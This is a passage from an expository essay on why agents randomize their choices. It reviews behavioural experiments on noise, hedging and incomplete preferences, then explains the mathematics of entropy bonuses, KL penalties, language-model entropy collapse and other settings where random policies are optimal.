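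Under the noise explanation, the 70 percent shows only that the person tends to prefer A to B. Adeney assumes betweenness, so M's value lies between those of A and B. The person should therefore put at least half the weight on A when choosing between A and M, and at least half on M when choosing between M and B.

To detect incomplete preferences, Adeney let people skip a question and receive an undisclosed mixture that the computer had chosen at random. Someone who can't rank A and B should also struggle to rank A and M, so a person who skips the first question should skip the second. People had to wait ten seconds before leaving any question, so that they wouldn't skip just to finish sooner.

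Adeney excluded 224 participants, mostly for failing a comprehension question. In the main version, the remaining participants skipped only 8.7 percent of the first questions. They put all the weight on one lottery in about half of the questions they answered and chose a mixture in the other half.

Adeney ran two other versions. In one, people learned before the second part that the lotteries they had specified earlier would appear again. In the other, they made ten separate choices between A and B, and the proportions of their answers determined M. The table shows the share of later answers that fitted each explanation. It includes only cases in which people first chose a mixture and then answered the later question.

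| | Main slider version | Slider, with notice that mixtures would return | Ten separate choices | Expected from random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits convex preferences | 14.8% | 23.7% | 11.4% | 18.2% |
| Fits noise | 75.7% | 75.7% | 78.4% | 59.6% |
| Fits neither | 20.2% | 18.4% | 19.0% | 32.3% |

The columns add up to more than 100 percent because some answers fit both theories. For instance, both theories predict that a person will put all the weight on M when it appears beside B, the lottery they liked less.

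Adeney concludes that noise is the main cause of mixing and that the data are evidence against convex preferences. In the main version, people returned to their own mixtures less often than they would have by answering at random. But the 75.7 percent figure overstates the case for noise. Adeney counts every later answer as fitting noise if the first mixture was exactly 50–50, because such a mixture does not show which lottery the person prefers. These 50–50 mixtures made up 30.6 percent of the cases. Without them, about 65 percent of the answers fit noise, compared with 54.5 percent expected by chance.

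A stricter version of the noise theory also predicts how far people will move the slider. M is closer in value to A than B is, so people should favour A less strongly over M than they did over B. Only 34.2 percent of answers in the main version matched the prediction in both direction and size, compared with about 25 percent expected by chance.

The test of convex preferences is stricter than it appears, because someone who really wants a mixture but isn't sure of the exact proportions would often fail it. Suppose the person with the 70–30 mixture, M, later puts 30 percent of the weight on A and 70 percent on M. A's overall probability is then 79 percent, less than one step from 70 on the original slider, but Adeney counts this as a failure of convexity.

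People chose their mixture, M, more often when the alternative was the lottery they had liked less. In the main version, they put at least 90 percent of the weight on M in 21 percent of those cases, and in 12 percent of cases when the alternative was the lottery they had favoured. When people knew that their mixtures would return, the figures rose to 32 and 17 percent. Some people may therefore have failed to recognize their mixtures in the main version. But even with the notice, they rarely chose M over the lottery they had favoured, which is the comparison where convexity and noise predict different choices.

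The way M appeared on the screen may also have made it less attractive. Adeney displayed it as a single lottery with at least as many possible prizes as A or B, and throughout the experiment people put less weight on lotteries with more possible prizes. Someone could therefore reject a mixture that they had liked when it was shown as a position between two simple lotteries.

The slider also makes it unclear what "noise" means. Random utility predicts that a person will choose different lotteries on different occasions, but it does not explain why they would choose a 70 percent chance of A in a single decision, unless they use the slider to express how strongly they prefer A. The version with ten separate choices avoids this problem, and the noise explanation did slightly better there.

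### Evidence for incomplete preferences

Adeney's results provide only limited evidence of incompleteness. People who had skipped a question skipped the related later question 24 percent of the time, compared with 6.4 percent for those who had answered. Skipping is therefore somewhat consistent, but far less than the theory predicts. Adeney thinks the method may underestimate incompleteness, because people like to answer questions and may distrust an undisclosed lottery. The method could also overestimate incompleteness, since someone who wants a random choice can get one by skipping.

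*Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) found more evidence of incompleteness in choices between a risky prospect (known odds) and an ambiguous one (unknown odds). In the first experiment, about half of the participants made choices that conflict with any theory that assumes both complete preferences and certainty independence. Certainty independence is a weaker form of the independence axiom. It requires only that the ranking of two options stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportions, with the same sure outcome.

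These participants might have had incomplete preferences, or complete preferences that violate certainty independence. Cettolin and Riedl designed a second task to distinguish the two. Of the participants with the unusual pattern, about half behaved as incomplete preferences predict, about a third seemed to prefer randomizing between the risky and ambiguous prospects, and the rest fitted both explanations. If these proportions hold in general, roughly a quarter of all participants fit only the incompleteness explanation and a sixth fit only the randomization explanation.

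Further experiments ruled out mistakes, regret aversion and distorted probabilities as causes of the pattern. This is better evidence for incompleteness than inconsistent choices alone, because the second task tested incompleteness against a specific alternative. But the results may not apply to gambles with known odds, since people may find it hard to compare known odds with unknown ones even if they have no trouble ranking ordinary lotteries. People can also prefer to mix a risky prospect with an ambiguous one as a hedge against unknown odds, as with Raiffa's coin.

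### Gains and losses

Agranov and Ortoleva mention in their overview that people who liked mixing gains disliked mixing losses. A simple noise model does not predict this reversal, because people should switch between two losses as often as between two gains if the losses are just as close in value. Indifference does not explain the dislike of mixing losses either, since indifferent people would be willing to accept a mixture in both cases.

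*Revealing a Reference Dependent Preference for Mixing* is a registered plan for a laboratory experiment to test for the reversal. In one condition, people choose mixtures of lotteries with prizes of $2, $10 and $30. In the other, they start with $30 and the same lotteries appear as losses of $28, $20 or nothing. The final payments are identical, so anyone who ranks lotteries only by the final payment should choose the same mixtures both times. Each person sees both versions, and half see the losses first.

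If people mix the gains but not the losses, a fixed convex ranking of final payments cannot explain their choices. They could still measure gains and losses from the amount they start with, and have convex preferences over gains and the opposite preferences over losses. Noise could explain the difference only if the wording changed how far apart the lotteries seemed, so the experiment would also have to measure how close they seem in each condition.

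### Signs of conflict during the choice

People's movements while they decide can provide evidence that their final choices do not. In *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, Adamo and Coricelli repeated the 2017 experiment with 49 students and recorded each student's mouse path. The pointer started at the bottom of the screen, and the two gambles appeared in the top corners. A path that curves towards the rejected gamble suggests that the student was also drawn to it. Adamo and Coricelli measured the area between each path and a straight line to the chosen gamble.

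They reason that if noise causes a switch, the student should show more conflict on that occasion. If the student is instead following a plan to vary answers, a switch need not involve more conflict than a repeated answer.

In the spaced repeats, 84 percent of the students switched at least once. Twelve students switched even when one gamble dominated the other, and their paths curved more when they switched, which suggests that their switches were mistakes. The other students' paths looked much the same whether they switched or not. Adamo and Coricelli interpret this as a sign of deliberate randomization.

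In the consecutive repeats, 65 percent switched. The paths curved most on the first answer and were much straighter on the next two. This could be because students made a plan at the start or because they became familiar with the question.

The mouse-tracking data are weak evidence against noise. When two gambles are almost equally good, noise could tip the choice either way with about the same amount of conflict, so similar paths do not show that a student had a plan. In the consecutive repeats, more curved paths did predict switching, which Adamo and Coricelli also attribute to deliberation. If both similar and different paths count as signs of deliberation, the measure does little to distinguish deliberation from noise.

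Two other results from Adamo and Coricelli are also reasons for caution. On the hard questions, students who switched in the spaced repeats were not significantly more likely to switch in the consecutive ones, so the two kinds of switching may have different causes. A model of expected utility with errors also fitted somewhat better than a simple model in which people toss a coin when nearly indifferent, though they consider the comparison inconclusive. They acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish regret from hedging.

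Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, looked for features of gambles that make people switch their choices. They gave 109 students in Rome ten pairs of gambles, four times each at intervals and then three times in a row. In one pair, the first gamble paid 10 with 75 percent probability and 30 otherwise. The second had a higher average payment, with a 50 percent chance of 30 and a 37.5 percent chance of nothing. The two most noticeable features, the chance of the top prize and the chance of nothing, favoured different gambles.

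Students were more likely to switch when such features conflicted. In one analysis, conflict more than doubled the odds that an answer would differ from the student's first answer to the same question. Manghi and colleagues propose that people switch so that they can occasionally try for the top prize. Their evidence is that, in conflicting pairs, an answer was especially likely to differ from the first one if it was the gamble with the better chance of that prize.

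This last result could also come from noise. If a student usually prefers the safer gamble, a random change from their first answer will probably be to the riskier one. Noise may also increase when the gambles' features conflict, as in the moderate utility model, because the conflict makes them harder to compare. A person whose utility functions disagree about the gambles would be unable to rank them in the same situations.

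Manghi and colleagues conclude that differences in average payment do not explain the switching. Their first analysis supports this, but in the analyses that account for conflict, each extra unit of difference in average payment reduced the odds of switching by roughly 16 to 20 percent. Closeness in average payment and conflict both seem to matter, but the experiment included only seven pairs without a dominated option, too few to separate their effects reliably.

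### How well the evidence supports each explanation

Noise is the best-supported explanation for switching between spaced repeats of a question. It explains why people switch more when options are close, and the Zurich experiment shows that their switching rarely reproduces the mixtures they request. But the noise must depend on how easily people can compare the options, or it wrongly predicts that they will often choose dominated ones. Noise is a much poorer explanation of why people pay for a coin flip or choose mixtures across a wide and orderly range of sure amounts.

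There is good evidence that some people randomize deliberately, but less evidence that they do so to hedge. Many people say they are hedging, and convex preferences can describe many of the mixtures they choose. Adeney's experiment is the most direct test of whether people prefer a mixture to its parts, and most participants' choices did not show that preference. This result counts against hedging as the usual cause of mixing, but it does not rule out hedging for a minority, because small errors can make someone fail the test.

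The best evidence for incompleteness comes from choices between known and unknown odds. When the odds are known, people rarely skip a question if given the chance, and those who skip one usually answer the next. This may mean most people can rank ordinary gambles, or that they would rather give an uncertain answer than none.

Regret has the least direct support as an explanation. A wish to avoid responsibility fits some coin experiments, but Cettolin and Riedl ruled out regret as the cause of their results, and most other studies did not vary what people learn about the rejected option. Hoelzemann and Loewenfeld's design is better suited to isolating regret, especially if experimenters also varied whether people learn the rejected option's outcome.

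## Entropy bonuses and KL penalties in training

Developers write a trained agent's training objective, whereas experimenters have to infer a person's objective from choices. Some training objectives explicitly reward random behaviour, so we can calculate when a mixture is best and compare the result with hedging and noise.

### How an entropy bonus produces a softmax policy

Suppose an agent chooses once from a list of actions. Action a brings reward r(a), and the policy π takes it with probability π(a). An entropy bonus adds α times the policy's entropy to its expected reward:

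J(π) = Σ π(a)·r(a) − α Σ π(a)·log π(a)

The number α sets the price of entropy in units of reward, and the logarithms are natural ones. Raising π(a) slightly changes J at the rate

r(a) − α·log π(a) − α.

At the best policy, this rate is the same for every action. Otherwise, moving some probability to an action with a higher rate would increase J. It follows that r(a) − α·log π(a) is constant, and since the probabilities add up to 1,

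π(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Σ_b exp(r(b)/α).

The softmax policy with temperature α maximizes expected reward plus α times entropy. It gives every action some probability, because the rate at which entropy increases with π(a) grows without limit as π(a) approaches zero. Its score on this objective is α·log Σ_b exp(r(b)/α).

Suppose action A has a reward of 1, action B has a reward of 0.8, and the entropy bonus has weight α = 0.1. Always taking A scores 1, since a deterministic policy has no entropy. The best policy takes A with probability 0.881 and B with probability 0.119. Its expected reward is 0.976, but the entropy bonus adds 0.037, for a total of 1.013. This mixture therefore scores higher on the training objective than always taking either action.

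### Why the bonus differs from hedging

A hedging agent would always take A here, because it cares only about the resulting lottery and A is certain to yield more. The entropy bonus instead rewards the agent for spreading probability over actions, even if some are worse in every way.

Now suppose the developers add a second button that does exactly what B does. The agent can reach the same lotteries over outcomes as before, so a hedging agent would not change its behaviour. The softmax policy, however, gives A a probability of 0.787 and each copy of B a probability of 0.107, which raises the total probability of the worse outcome from 0.119 to 0.213. No fixed ranking of lotteries over outcomes can explain this change unless the agent is indifferent.

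We could keep a fixed ranking by treating "0.8 from the first button" and "0.8 from the second button" as different outcomes. The objective is then a convex, non-expected-utility preference over lotteries. As with the tossed coin in the first section, the classification depends on what counts as an outcome.

A one-step softmax policy also always satisfies regularity, which hedging can violate. A new option adds a positive term to the denominator of the softmax formula and doesn't change the other numerators, so the probability of every existing option falls.

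The bonus also gives the agent no reason to use an outside randomizer, because it counts only randomness in the agent's own policy. If a third button chose A 88.1 percent of the time and B otherwise, always pressing it would score 0.976, less than always taking A. Some of the people in earlier experiments, by contrast, paid for a device to choose for them.

### KL penalties

Developers often want a trained agent to stay close to an earlier policy, such as a language model before reinforcement learning. A KL penalty subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy π₀:

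J(π) = Σ π(a)·r(a) − β Σ π(a)·log[π(a)/π₀(a)]

The same steps as before, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out for language models, give

π(a) ∝ π₀(a)·exp(r(a)/β).

The best policy multiplies the reference's odds of A over B by exp([r(A) − r(B)]/β). With the same rewards and β = 0.1, that factor is 7.4. If the reference takes each action half the time, the best policy again takes A 88 percent of the time. If the reference takes A only 10 percent of the time, the best policy takes it 45 percent of the time, so the worse action is still more likely. If the reference never takes A, the best policy never does either, because any chance of taking A would make the penalty infinite.

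When two actions have equal rewards, the policy keeps the reference's odds between them exactly, whether those are 50–50 or 99–1. A KL penalty therefore pushes the policy to be as random as the reference, not to be random in general, and it discourages extra randomness when the reference is nearly certain.

With a KL penalty, duplicating an action need not change the policy's choices. If the reference splits B's old probability between its two buttons, their total probability after training stays at 0.119. It rises to 0.213 only if the reference gives all three buttons equal probability. The trained policy can also violate regularity if adding an option makes the reference more likely to choose A.

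*Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a KL penalty towards a uniform reference as equivalent to maximizing entropy. This is right for a single choice among n actions, because the two objectives differ only by the constant β·log n. The equivalence can fail over several steps if the number of available actions varies.

### Entropy now and entropy later

A developer can apply the entropy term only to the current choice, or include the entropy of later choices in the value of what the agent does now. The second version is standard in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds up rewards and entropy bonuses over the whole run. The value of a situation s is then

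V(s) = α·log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/α),

where Q(s,a) is the total the agent can expect, including later bonuses, after taking action a. If n actions are equally good, each with value Q, the situation is worth Q + α·log n. More actions make it more valuable, even if they all do the same thing.

Suppose one door gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, while another gives 0.8 and leads to a room with ten buttons that do nothing. The entropy coefficient α is 0.1. If the entropy term applies only to the current step, the agent takes the second door 12 percent of the time. If future entropy also counts, the room adds 0.1·log 10, or 0.23, to the second door's value, raising it to 1.03. The agent then takes that door 58 percent of the time, even though its reward is a fifth lower.

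The bonus rewards this agent only for spreading probability over the ten buttons, which give it no useful flexibility, though an observer might conclude that it wants to keep its options open. With a KL penalty towards a uniform reference, the room adds nothing to the agent's objective, because the reference already presses the buttons evenly.

The entropy term can also appear directly in the training loss. For language models, a common version uses the average entropy of the token distributions in a response. This usually spreads out each token's distribution without crediting earlier tokens for leading to contexts where later tokens have high entropy. Two agents trained "with an entropy bonus" may therefore differ in whether they have any incentive to seek out situations with many actions.

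### Adversaries and hidden goals

Maximum-entropy training is meant to help an agent explore, but this does not explain why the final policy should be random. In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) point out that many papers train a random policy and then evaluate its deterministic version. They identify two problems in which the random policy is itself the best answer.

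The first is a game against an adversary who changes the rewards. The agent commits to a policy π. The adversary then picks any probability distribution q over the actions and adds −α·log q(a) to the reward for action a. The adversary wants the agent to do badly, so it minimizes

Σ π(a)·[r(a) − α·log q(a)].

The minimum occurs when q equals π, and the agent then receives its expected reward plus α times its entropy. The policy with the best worst case therefore maximizes expected reward plus the entropy bonus.

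In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.8, the adversary's best reply to the softmax policy adds 0.013 to A and 0.213 to B, so both actions are worth 1.013. If the agent always took A, the adversary would add nothing to A, and the agent would get 1. Mixing helps only because the adversary cannot see which action the agent has drawn. If it could, it would add nothing to that action, and the agent would do best by always taking A.

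This adversary is unusual because it can only add bonuses. With a finite list of actions, −log q(a) is never negative, so the adversary can keep the bonuses for some actions small only by making others large. A guarantee against it therefore provides little assurance against an opponent who can cut the reward for A in half.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, extend the analysis to changes in how the environment responds to actions. For these changes, they prove only a lower bound on worst-case performance, and the agent has to train on a different, more pessimistic reward. They also find that robustness requires a fairly large entropy coefficient, and acknowledge that their results may not hold for the kinds of disturbance that engineers usually study.

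In one set of experiments, a simulated robot learned to insert a peg into a hole, and then an optimizer moved the hole to the worst nearby position. With small shifts, policies trained with and without the entropy bonus both succeeded almost every time. With shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the policy trained with the bonus still worked. It had learned many routes to the hole, while the other always took the same one. This is good evidence that entropy bonuses can produce robust behaviour, but the agent faced no adversary during training and did not need to anticipate one.

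The second problem involves a hidden goal. Imagine that a cookie is in one of two jars, and that an agent keeps opening jars until it finds the cookie. If its policy is the same on every attempt and opens the right jar with probability π, it needs 1/π attempts on average. Eysenbach and Levine treat the number of attempts as the agent's regret. If p(i) is the probability that the cookie is in jar i, the agent should minimize

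Σ p(i)/π(i), which gives π(i) ∝ √p(i).

Randomizing is best here because the agent repeats one fixed policy and cannot learn from failure. If the odds are 80 to 20, the best policy opens the likelier jar two-thirds of the time and needs 1.8 attempts on average. An agent that always opens the likelier jar may never find the cookie. An agent that remembers its last attempt can open the likelier jar first and then the other, which takes only 1.2 attempts on average.

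An entropy bonus with α = 1 produces the square-root policy if the reward for each jar is half the logarithm of its probability. The calculation also works in reverse. The policy that takes A 88.1 percent of the time came from rewards of 1 and 0.8, with no hidden goal, but it would also be ideal for a forgetful searcher who believes that the goal is behind A with probability 0.982.

Eysenbach and Levine suggest that such problems might help explain why people and animals match probabilities. But the square-root rule does not fit the students in *Stable Randomization* well. For a bet that wins 80 percent of the time, the rule predicts choosing it 67 percent of the time, but the students who mixed came much closer to 80 percent.

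### Perturbed utility

Economists have studied the same mathematics as a theory of human choice. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, consider an agent that chooses probabilities p(z) to maximize

Σ [u(z)·p(z) − c(p(z))],

where c is a convex cost. If c(p) = α·p·log p, this is expected utility plus an entropy bonus, and the agent follows the same logit rule as a noisy one. Other costs give different rules, some of which no random utility model can reproduce.

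Fudenberg and colleagues also show that the cost can come from uncertainty about one's own tastes. Nature adds an amount unknown to the agent to the utility of each option, trying to leave the agent as badly off as possible, but is penalized for small additions. With the entropy cost, Nature adds −α·log p(z), the same bonus that Eysenbach and Levine's adversary chooses. Fudenberg and colleagues also suggest that the agent may fear regret about options it rarely picks, or that avoiding mistakes may take effort.

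These interpretations imply the same choices from a fixed menu but can differ on which menu the agent would prefer. Fudenberg and colleagues note that choices from fixed menus cannot reveal whether an agent likes larger menus. For example, in every row of the table, the agent takes A 88 percent of the time without the second copy of B and 79 percent of the time with it.

| Why the agent follows the softmax rule | Value of A and B | Value with a second copy of B | Wants the copy? |
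|---|---|---|---|
| It values entropy, or faces the adversary | 1.013 | 1.024 | Yes |
| Its tastes vary, and it values choosing after it knows them | 1.013 | 1.024 | Yes |
| It makes mistakes | 0.976 | 0.957 | No |
| It pays for departing from an even choice | 0.943 | 0.914 | No |

### Why an equivalence does not show hedging

The robustness theorem shows that one policy solves two problems, but not which problem an agent is solving or whether the agent represents an adversary at all. Similarly, a thrown ball's path minimizes a certain mathematical quantity, but we don't infer that the ball is trying to minimize it.

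The existence of a matching adversary is also weak evidence because one is so easy to construct. Fudenberg and colleagues construct one for every cost function in their model, and Eysenbach and Levine note that other measures of entropy would give other sets of rewards. Since the set of possible rewards comes from the entropy formula, the agent's softmax behaviour cannot be independent evidence that it is trying to guard against those rewards.

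An agent that hedges against uncertain rewards should change its behaviour when the uncertainty disappears. Once it knows that A's reward is 1 and B's is 0.8, it has no reason to take B. A policy that has learned to apply a softmax at a fixed temperature will still take B 12 percent of the time. The training objective rewards randomizing in both cases, so an observer has to vary the agent's information to tell the two apart.

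### How language models lose entropy

Developers now train many language models on mathematics and programming problems, using a program that checks the answers and rewards correct ones. Without an entropy bonus or KL penalty, the objective is just expected reward, and the models usually become much less random.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in this way. Entropy fell towards zero in all of them. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73 percent of the loss of entropy and 76 percent of the improvement in test scores. The scores R closely followed the formula

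R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where H is entropy and a and b depend on the model and the data. For one family of models, Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 steps and predicted scores over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

They explain the decline in entropy by how a token's probability relates to its advantage, which is how much better than average the result is when the model picks that token. Rewarding a token that is already likely concentrates the distribution, while rewarding a rare one spreads it out. In their runs, the more likely tokens also tended to have higher advantages, so entropy kept falling.

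A model can lose entropy even when all good answers earn the same reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used very simple models that pick each symbol based on the previous one, and rewarded every valid output equally. In all eight random starting models, the share of valid outputs approached 100 percent while entropy approached zero. The models became narrow because they were too simple to be both varied and reliable. A model of the same kind could have stayed much closer to the intended spread of outputs, but only 43 percent of its outputs would have been valid.

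*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward causes policies to concentrate on a few outcomes, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the usual KL objective itself selects a narrow policy, whichever algorithm optimizes it. By contrast, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse if the reference policy gives every action some probability.

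The formula for the best policy reconciles these claims. With β = 0.02 and a reference that is equally likely to take A or B, the best policy still takes B, but only about once in 22,000 choices. If two correct answers earn the same reward and the reference favours one by 99 to 1, the trained model will too. The proof rules out probabilities of exactly zero, but a model can still give the same answer nearly every time.

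### How developers keep models random

Adding a plain entropy bonus is less effective than we might expect. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a bonus coefficient of 0.005. By step 40, its next-token probabilities were almost uniform over the whole vocabulary, and it was writing nonsense. A coefficient of 0.001 did not cause this.

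The duplicated button shows why a large vocabulary makes the bonus so sensitive. Suppose one token has a reward of 1 and 100,000 useless tokens have a reward of 0.8 each. With α = 0.01, the softmax policy picks a useless token 0.02 percent of the time. With α = 0.02, it does so 82 percent of the time. Each useless token is individually unlikely, but together they offer a great deal of entropy. (Real models choose thousands of tokens in a row, so these values of α are not comparable to the coefficients in the experiment.)

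Jiang and colleagues instead measured entropy only among the more likely tokens at each position, and only at the positions where the model was most uncertain. They also rewarded the model for keeping this entropy near its starting level rather than for increasing it. Their method averaged 54.6 percent on five mathematics benchmarks when the most common of several answers was scored, compared with 49.2 percent for the plain bonus and 48.7 percent for training without a bonus.

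A KL penalty works well only if the reference model suits the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared a KL penalty with a method that rehearses different correct solutions found during training. On a planning task, where the original model already gave varied answers, a strong penalty preserved more diversity than rehearsal, and the model solved 82.5 percent of problems within eight attempts, compared with 79.7 percent for rehearsal. On a mathematical task, the same penalty cut the success rate to 20.7 percent, compared with 81.6 percent for rehearsal.

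Entropy also depends on clipping, a limit that common training methods place on how far a token's probability can move in one round of updates. Clipping has nothing to do with what the developers want the model to value. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated its effect by analysing training with completely random rewards. The upper limit lowered entropy because it tends to stop unlikely tokens from becoming more likely, while the lower limit raised entropy because it stops them from becoming even less likely. Both effects depend on pretrained language models putting most of their probability on a few tokens.

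In *Learning on the Job* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on programming problems steadily lost entropy and did poorly on tests when the upper limit was 0.2. With a limit of 0.28, entropy rose and test accuracy was much higher. This counts against reading Cui and colleagues' formula as a general law that models must lose entropy to perform better. Cui and colleagues also acknowledge that other training set-ups show different patterns.

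The clipping results seriously complicate inferring an objective from behaviour. Two models trained on the same rewards, both without an entropy bonus, can differ greatly in randomness because of a technical setting. The more random model does not necessarily have a stronger preference for mixtures or value the options more equally.

Low entropy can also mean different things. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents on long tasks, treats falling entropy as healthy while rewards are still rising. If entropy keeps falling after rewards level off, the method resumes training from an earlier version of the agent with a stronger entropy bonus. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models that lost more entropy were also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to their accuracy. A model that gives the same answer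 99 times out of 100 after such training may therefore have little more reason to prefer that answer than it had before.

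## Other reasons why a random policy can be best

Without an entropy bonus, an agent in a standard decision process does not need to act at random, because some deterministic policy does at least as well as every random one. This result assumes that there are finitely many situations and actions, that the agent observes everything about its current situation that matters for the future, and that the environment responds to each action with fixed probabilities. It also assumes that a single reward adds up over the run, sometimes with a discount for later rewards, and that the agent's score is the expected total.

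The earlier proof about mixtures applies in each situation if we replace utility with the total reward each action can lead to. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) gives a geometric version of the proof. Expected reward is a linear function of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible frequencies form a shape whose corners are deterministic policies, and a linear function always reaches its maximum at a corner.

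If one of the conditions fails, a random policy can be strictly better, although the agent may still be maximizing expected utility.

### Hidden information and no memory

Imagine a robot that starts in one of two rooms with equal probability and has to reach a charger between them. It must move right from the left room and left from the right room, but the rooms look alike. A wrong move leaves it in place. The robot has no memory, so it must use the same policy for every move.

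If the robot always moves right, it reaches the charger immediately from the left room and never from the right one. If it tosses a fair coin before each move, it needs two moves on average from either room. Suppose reaching the charger is worth 1, and each extra move reduces this by 10 percent. Always moving right is then worth 0.5, and tossing the coin is worth 0.91. A robot that remembered its last move could try right and then left, which is worth 0.95.

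The robot is still maximizing expected utility over whole runs. If it tossed a coin once, at the start, to choose between "always right" and "always left", it would get an expected utility of 0.5, the same as with either policy alone. Tossing the coin before every move is better because it can produce a run of right and then left, which no deterministic policy without memory can do. As in the search for the cookie, an agent with memory would not need the coin.

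*Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey, describes a robot with the same problem. It is looking for a printer, and with any deterministic policy that ignores the past, it takes infinitely many steps on average. The best policy need not choose each action with equal probability. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) gives an example with three hidden states in which the best memoryless policy takes one of two actions with probability about 0.39. *Geometry and Determinism* shows that how much randomness an agent may need depends on how many observations are ambiguous. With two actions and one ambiguous observation, the agent needs to randomize only when it sees that observation.

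Randomizing does not always make up for missing information. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021), an agent does not know which of two environments it is in, and their goals are at opposite ends of a branching path. The best deterministic policy without memory earns about half of what an agent with memory could. Random policies without memory also do badly, because reaching either end takes a long series of identical turns.

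### A limit on average risk

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, with a reward of 1 and a risk of 0.2, or a slow route, with a reward of 0.5 and no risk. Its developers limit its average risk to 0.1. Always taking the fast route breaks the limit, and always taking the slow one earns 0.5. If the robot takes each route half the time, its average risk is 0.1 and it earns 0.75 on average, the most the limit allows.

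The developers could instead subtract a penalty for risk from the robot's reward. At a penalty of 2.5 per unit of risk, the fast route is worth 1 − 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as the slow one. The robot is then indifferent between all mixtures of the two, including ones that break the limit. If the penalty is slightly lower, it always takes the fast route, and if it is slightly higher, it always takes the slow one. No penalty makes the even mixture the only best policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) explains that this is a general problem with replacing limits with penalties.

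The robot has an ordinary expected-utility objective under a fixed price, but strictly prefers to randomize under the limit. It then ranks the slow route above the fast one, which breaks the limit, and ranks an even mixture above both. This violates independence and betweenness. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to show that a constraint can violate continuity too. In the robot's case, even a tiny increase in the chance of the fast route makes the best mixture unacceptable.

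The two robots respond differently to sweetening. If the reward for the fast route rises to 1.1, the robot with the limit still takes each route half the time, while the robot with a risk penalty of 2.5 always takes the fast route. Flipping a coin helps the robot with the limit only because the limit applies to the average over trips. If it applied to every trip, the robot would always take the slow route.

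In another of Szepesvári's examples, an agent that starts on the left can stay there or move right. Moving earns 1 on the main reward but loses 1 on a second reward, whose average must not be negative. Runs that start on the right earn 1 on both. If three-quarters of runs start on the left, the best policy in those runs is to move right a third of the time. If only half start there, the best policy is always to move right. This agent's choice depends partly on what could have happened instead, like that of Machina's mother, who considers the chance Benjamin has already had.

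The agent usually needs little randomness to satisfy a limit. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With one limit, the agent therefore has to mix two actions in at most one situation. If its surroundings vary enough, it may not need to randomize. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) proves that deterministic policies are sufficient when no single situation has a positive probability of occurring. For example, the delivery robot could take the fast route whenever the temperature is above its median. An observer who did not record the temperature might think the robot was choosing at random.

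### Opponents who predict the agent

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock loses every round to an opponent who knows its policy. If it plays each move a third of the time at random, it breaks even on average, because knowing its policy no longer reveals its next move. Szepesvári points out that if the opponent will always play each move with probability one third, every policy breaks even. The agent has a reason to randomize only because the opponent would adapt to any other policy.

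This agent can be maximizing its expected winnings. The proof about mixtures does not apply, because the opponent's move depends on the agent's policy. Always playing the same move, whether rock, paper or scissors, leads to a certain loss, and a mixture of these three outcomes is also a certain loss. The random policy produces a different lottery, with equal chances of a win, a loss and a draw, because the opponent can no longer choose a move that is sure to win.

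A random policy can also be best when the agent has no real opponent. Robust control methods choose the policy with the best worst-case result, as if an opponent called nature picked the environment to hurt the agent. *Distributionally robust stochastic optimal control* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a deterministic policy is optimal exactly when the problem has a saddle point. A saddle point is a pair of choices, one for the agent and one for nature, that neither side could improve by changing only its own choice. Rock-paper-scissors has no saddle point if the agent must pick a single move. When nature chooses from a set of possible rewards, the agent may also need memory. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a policy based only on the current situation is enough if the set is closed, bounded and includes every average of its members, but such a policy may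 have to be random.

If nature does not actually react to the policy, a strict preference for mixing comes from focusing on the worst case, as it does for people who accept Raiffa's coin or minimize their maximum regret. Maximizing expected reward under any single belief about the environment cannot produce this preference.

### Exploration

An agent that does not know which action is best has to try some that look worse. Murphy (2025), in an overview also called *Reinforcement Learning*, describes two common ways to do this at random. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated reward, but with a small probability ε it picks any action at random. Boltzmann exploration applies a softmax policy to the estimates. If two actions have estimated rewards of 4.9 and 5.1, and ε is 0.1, the ε-greedy agent takes the worse-looking action 5 percent of the time. Boltzmann exploration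 at a temperature of 1 takes it 45 percent of the time. If the estimates are 1 and 9, the ε-greedy agent still takes the worse-looking action 5 percent of the time, but Boltzmann exploration almost never does.

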